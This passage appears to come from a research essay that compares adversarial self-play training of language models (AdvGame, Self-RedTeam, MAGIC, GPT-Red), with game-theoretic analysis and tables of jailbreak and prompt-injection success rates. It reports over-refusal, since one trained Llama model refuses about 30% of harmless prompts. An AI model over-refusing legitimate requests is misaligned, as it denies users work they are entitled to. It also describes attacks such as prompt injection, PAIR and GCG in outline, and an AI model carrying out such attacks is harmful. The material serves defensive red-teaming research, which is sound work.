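In the zero-sum version, the attacker gains as much from provoking gibberish as from provoking a harmful answer, and gibberish is probably much easier to provoke. Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker's task would then be too easy and that the defender would not become robust. Under their payoffs, both players do better when responses are readable.

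This objection applies to a zero-sum game with AdvGame's own judge, but less clearly to Self-RedTeam. If the classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, a defender that answers a harmless prompt with gibberish gets the full $h+f$, so the defender benefits from poor responses, not the attacker. Liu and colleagues did find that training on the game alone made Qwen2.5-7B worse at ordinary conversation, lowering its AlpacaEval score from 33.4% to 20.7%. Adding supervised training on the model's own earlier responses raised the score to 34.9%.

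In practice, AdvGame's judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one. The attacker writes two versions of a starting prompt, the defender gives two responses to each, and both models train with the DPO loss on the judge's choices. If only one of the attacker's versions preserves the original meaning, that version wins.

### Solving for the defender first

General-sum games often have several equilibria, but Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has only one. Each player's objective includes a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Let $s$ be the starting prompt, $x$ the attacker's version and $y$ the response. The defender sees $x$ before answering, so its best policy for that prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. It is the usual solution of the RLHF objective:

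$$\pi^*(y \mid s,x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_{\mathrm{def}}(s,x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With the defender's policy settled, the attacker's problem also has a single solution:

$$\rho^*(x \mid s) \propto \rho_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[R_{\mathrm{att}}(s,x,y)\big]\Big)$$

If both learners solved these problems exactly and the defender went first, they would reach the equilibrium after one move each. The attacker couldn't gain by committing to a policy, because the defender's best reply to each prompt would be the same whatever the policy.

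The stag hunt shows why both the order of moves and the penalties matter here. If Row moves first and Column sees its choice, Column's best reply is to copy Row, so Row should hunt stag, and both get 4. But there is also a Nash equilibrium in which Row hunts hare because Column plans to hunt hare whatever Row does. This plan doesn't lower Column's payoff, because Row never hunts stag. A KL penalty removes this equilibrium because it keeps the probability of every action that the reference policy uses above zero. Column's reply to stag then affects its payoff, and always hunting hare is no longer a best response. The penalties also break ties between equally good choices.

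The argument assumes that the defender knows $s$, including whether the original request was harmful. The trained defender sees only $x$ and has to infer the rest, as Paulus and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two prompts, A and B, could each come from either kind of request. If the defender complies with A and deflects B, the attacker will send harmful requests as A and harmless ones as B. The defender should then switch the two, and the attacker should switch in response, which is matching pennies again. Because the defender's best reply to A depends on the attacker's policy, we can't solve for the defender first.

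The argument also treats each policy as a table of probabilities. The objectives are generally not concave in a network's weights, so the argument doesn't show that there is only one equilibrium between networks, or that training finds it.

### Safety and usefulness

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on two models. For Self-RedTeam, they used Liu and colleagues' published version of Qwen and trained their own version of Llama with the public code. The first four rows show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, the next two the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answered, and the last three general ability:

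| | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
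| XSTest, harmless | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame made Qwen much safer with few drawbacks. Llama became safer on all four tests, though only slightly on DAN. However, it refused 30% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, which resemble attacks. Paulus and colleagues attribute these refusals to the Llama attacker, which they consider too weak to produce enough harmless prompts of this kind for training.

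These tests use fixed prompts. PAIR, by contrast, is a program that keeps revising its attack in response to the model's answers. Its success rates on Qwen were 45.0% for the original model, 37.2% for Self-RedTeam and 7.2% for AdvGame. AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which uses the defender's weights to construct its attacks. GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam.

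The comparison favours AdvGame in two ways. Liu and colleagues' runs took two to four hours on four GPUs, while Paulus and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours on 16, or at least 48 times as many GPU-hours. Paulus and colleagues' Llama version of Self-RedTeam also seems worse than the original, since it lost more than half of the starting model's AlpacaEval score, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a 13% loss.

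Methods without an attacker model can make Llama about as safe as AdvGame does. Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, applied to the slightly older Llama 3 8B, allowed 7.0% and 7.3% of HarmBench attacks to succeed, and did far better than AdvGame on DAN. But those models scored only 20.7% and 22.1% on Arena-Hard, so AdvGame's main advantage was usefulness.

### What the game contributes

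Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Attacker stops learning to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| Current models write the training texts | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

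In the full method, the training texts come from versions of the attacker and defender whose weights are moving averages of each model's past weights. Using the current models instead worsened results the most, followed by changing the judge. Freezing the attacker, which turns the game into ordinary training, worsened results much less.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest a modest benefit from a learning attacker. With supervised training included, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 48.9% of the time after self-play and 56.6% after training on fixed prompts. On HarmBench, the figures were 16.1% and 15.9%. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded less often against a defender trained with a frozen attacker (12.7%) than against one trained in the full game (19.8%). But the defender trained with a frozen attacker answered only 81% of XSTest's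 harmless prompts, compared with 95% for the full game. A learning attacker may therefore help the defender refuse more selectively.

The clearest benefit of self-play is more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, it used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, but in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. Game theory predicts something like this, because a single action is always enough to best respond to a fixed opponent, whereas a mixed equilibrium requires several.

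These experiments don't show that general-sum payoffs are better, because Paulus and colleagues didn't test AdvGame with zero-sum payoffs. The AdvGame version closest to Self-RedTeam uses separate scores and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. On Qwen, 14.9% of HarmBench attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 16.8% against Self-RedTeam. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 22.3% and 41.1%. This version also uses separate models and a different judge, so the payoffs may not be the cause of these differences.

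Wen and colleagues' method, MAGIC, is evidence that zero-sum payoffs are not the main obstacle. It uses two models whose payoffs add up to zero, apart from a formatting reward for the attacker, and it also beat Self-RedTeam. On Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against MAGIC and 23.7% against Self-RedTeam, but the judge in that test had also been used to train MAGIC's defender. With GPT-4o as the judge and PAIR as the attacker, the rates were closer, at 25.3% for MAGIC and 31.9% for Self-RedTeam.

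OpenAI uses both kinds of payoff. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Most of its tasks involve prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the defender reads. When a program can check whether the defender broke a rule, the rewards are often symmetric, so one side wins and the other loses. In other tasks, the defender must also finish its original job. If it resists the attack but fails at the job, neither side succeeds, much as with gibberish in AdvGame.

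Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders because, with only one, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a smaller self-play experiment, later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, which suggests that the attackers were improving rather than cycling. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios kept out of training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against the new model. This test used only one strong attacker, so a better one might succeed more often.
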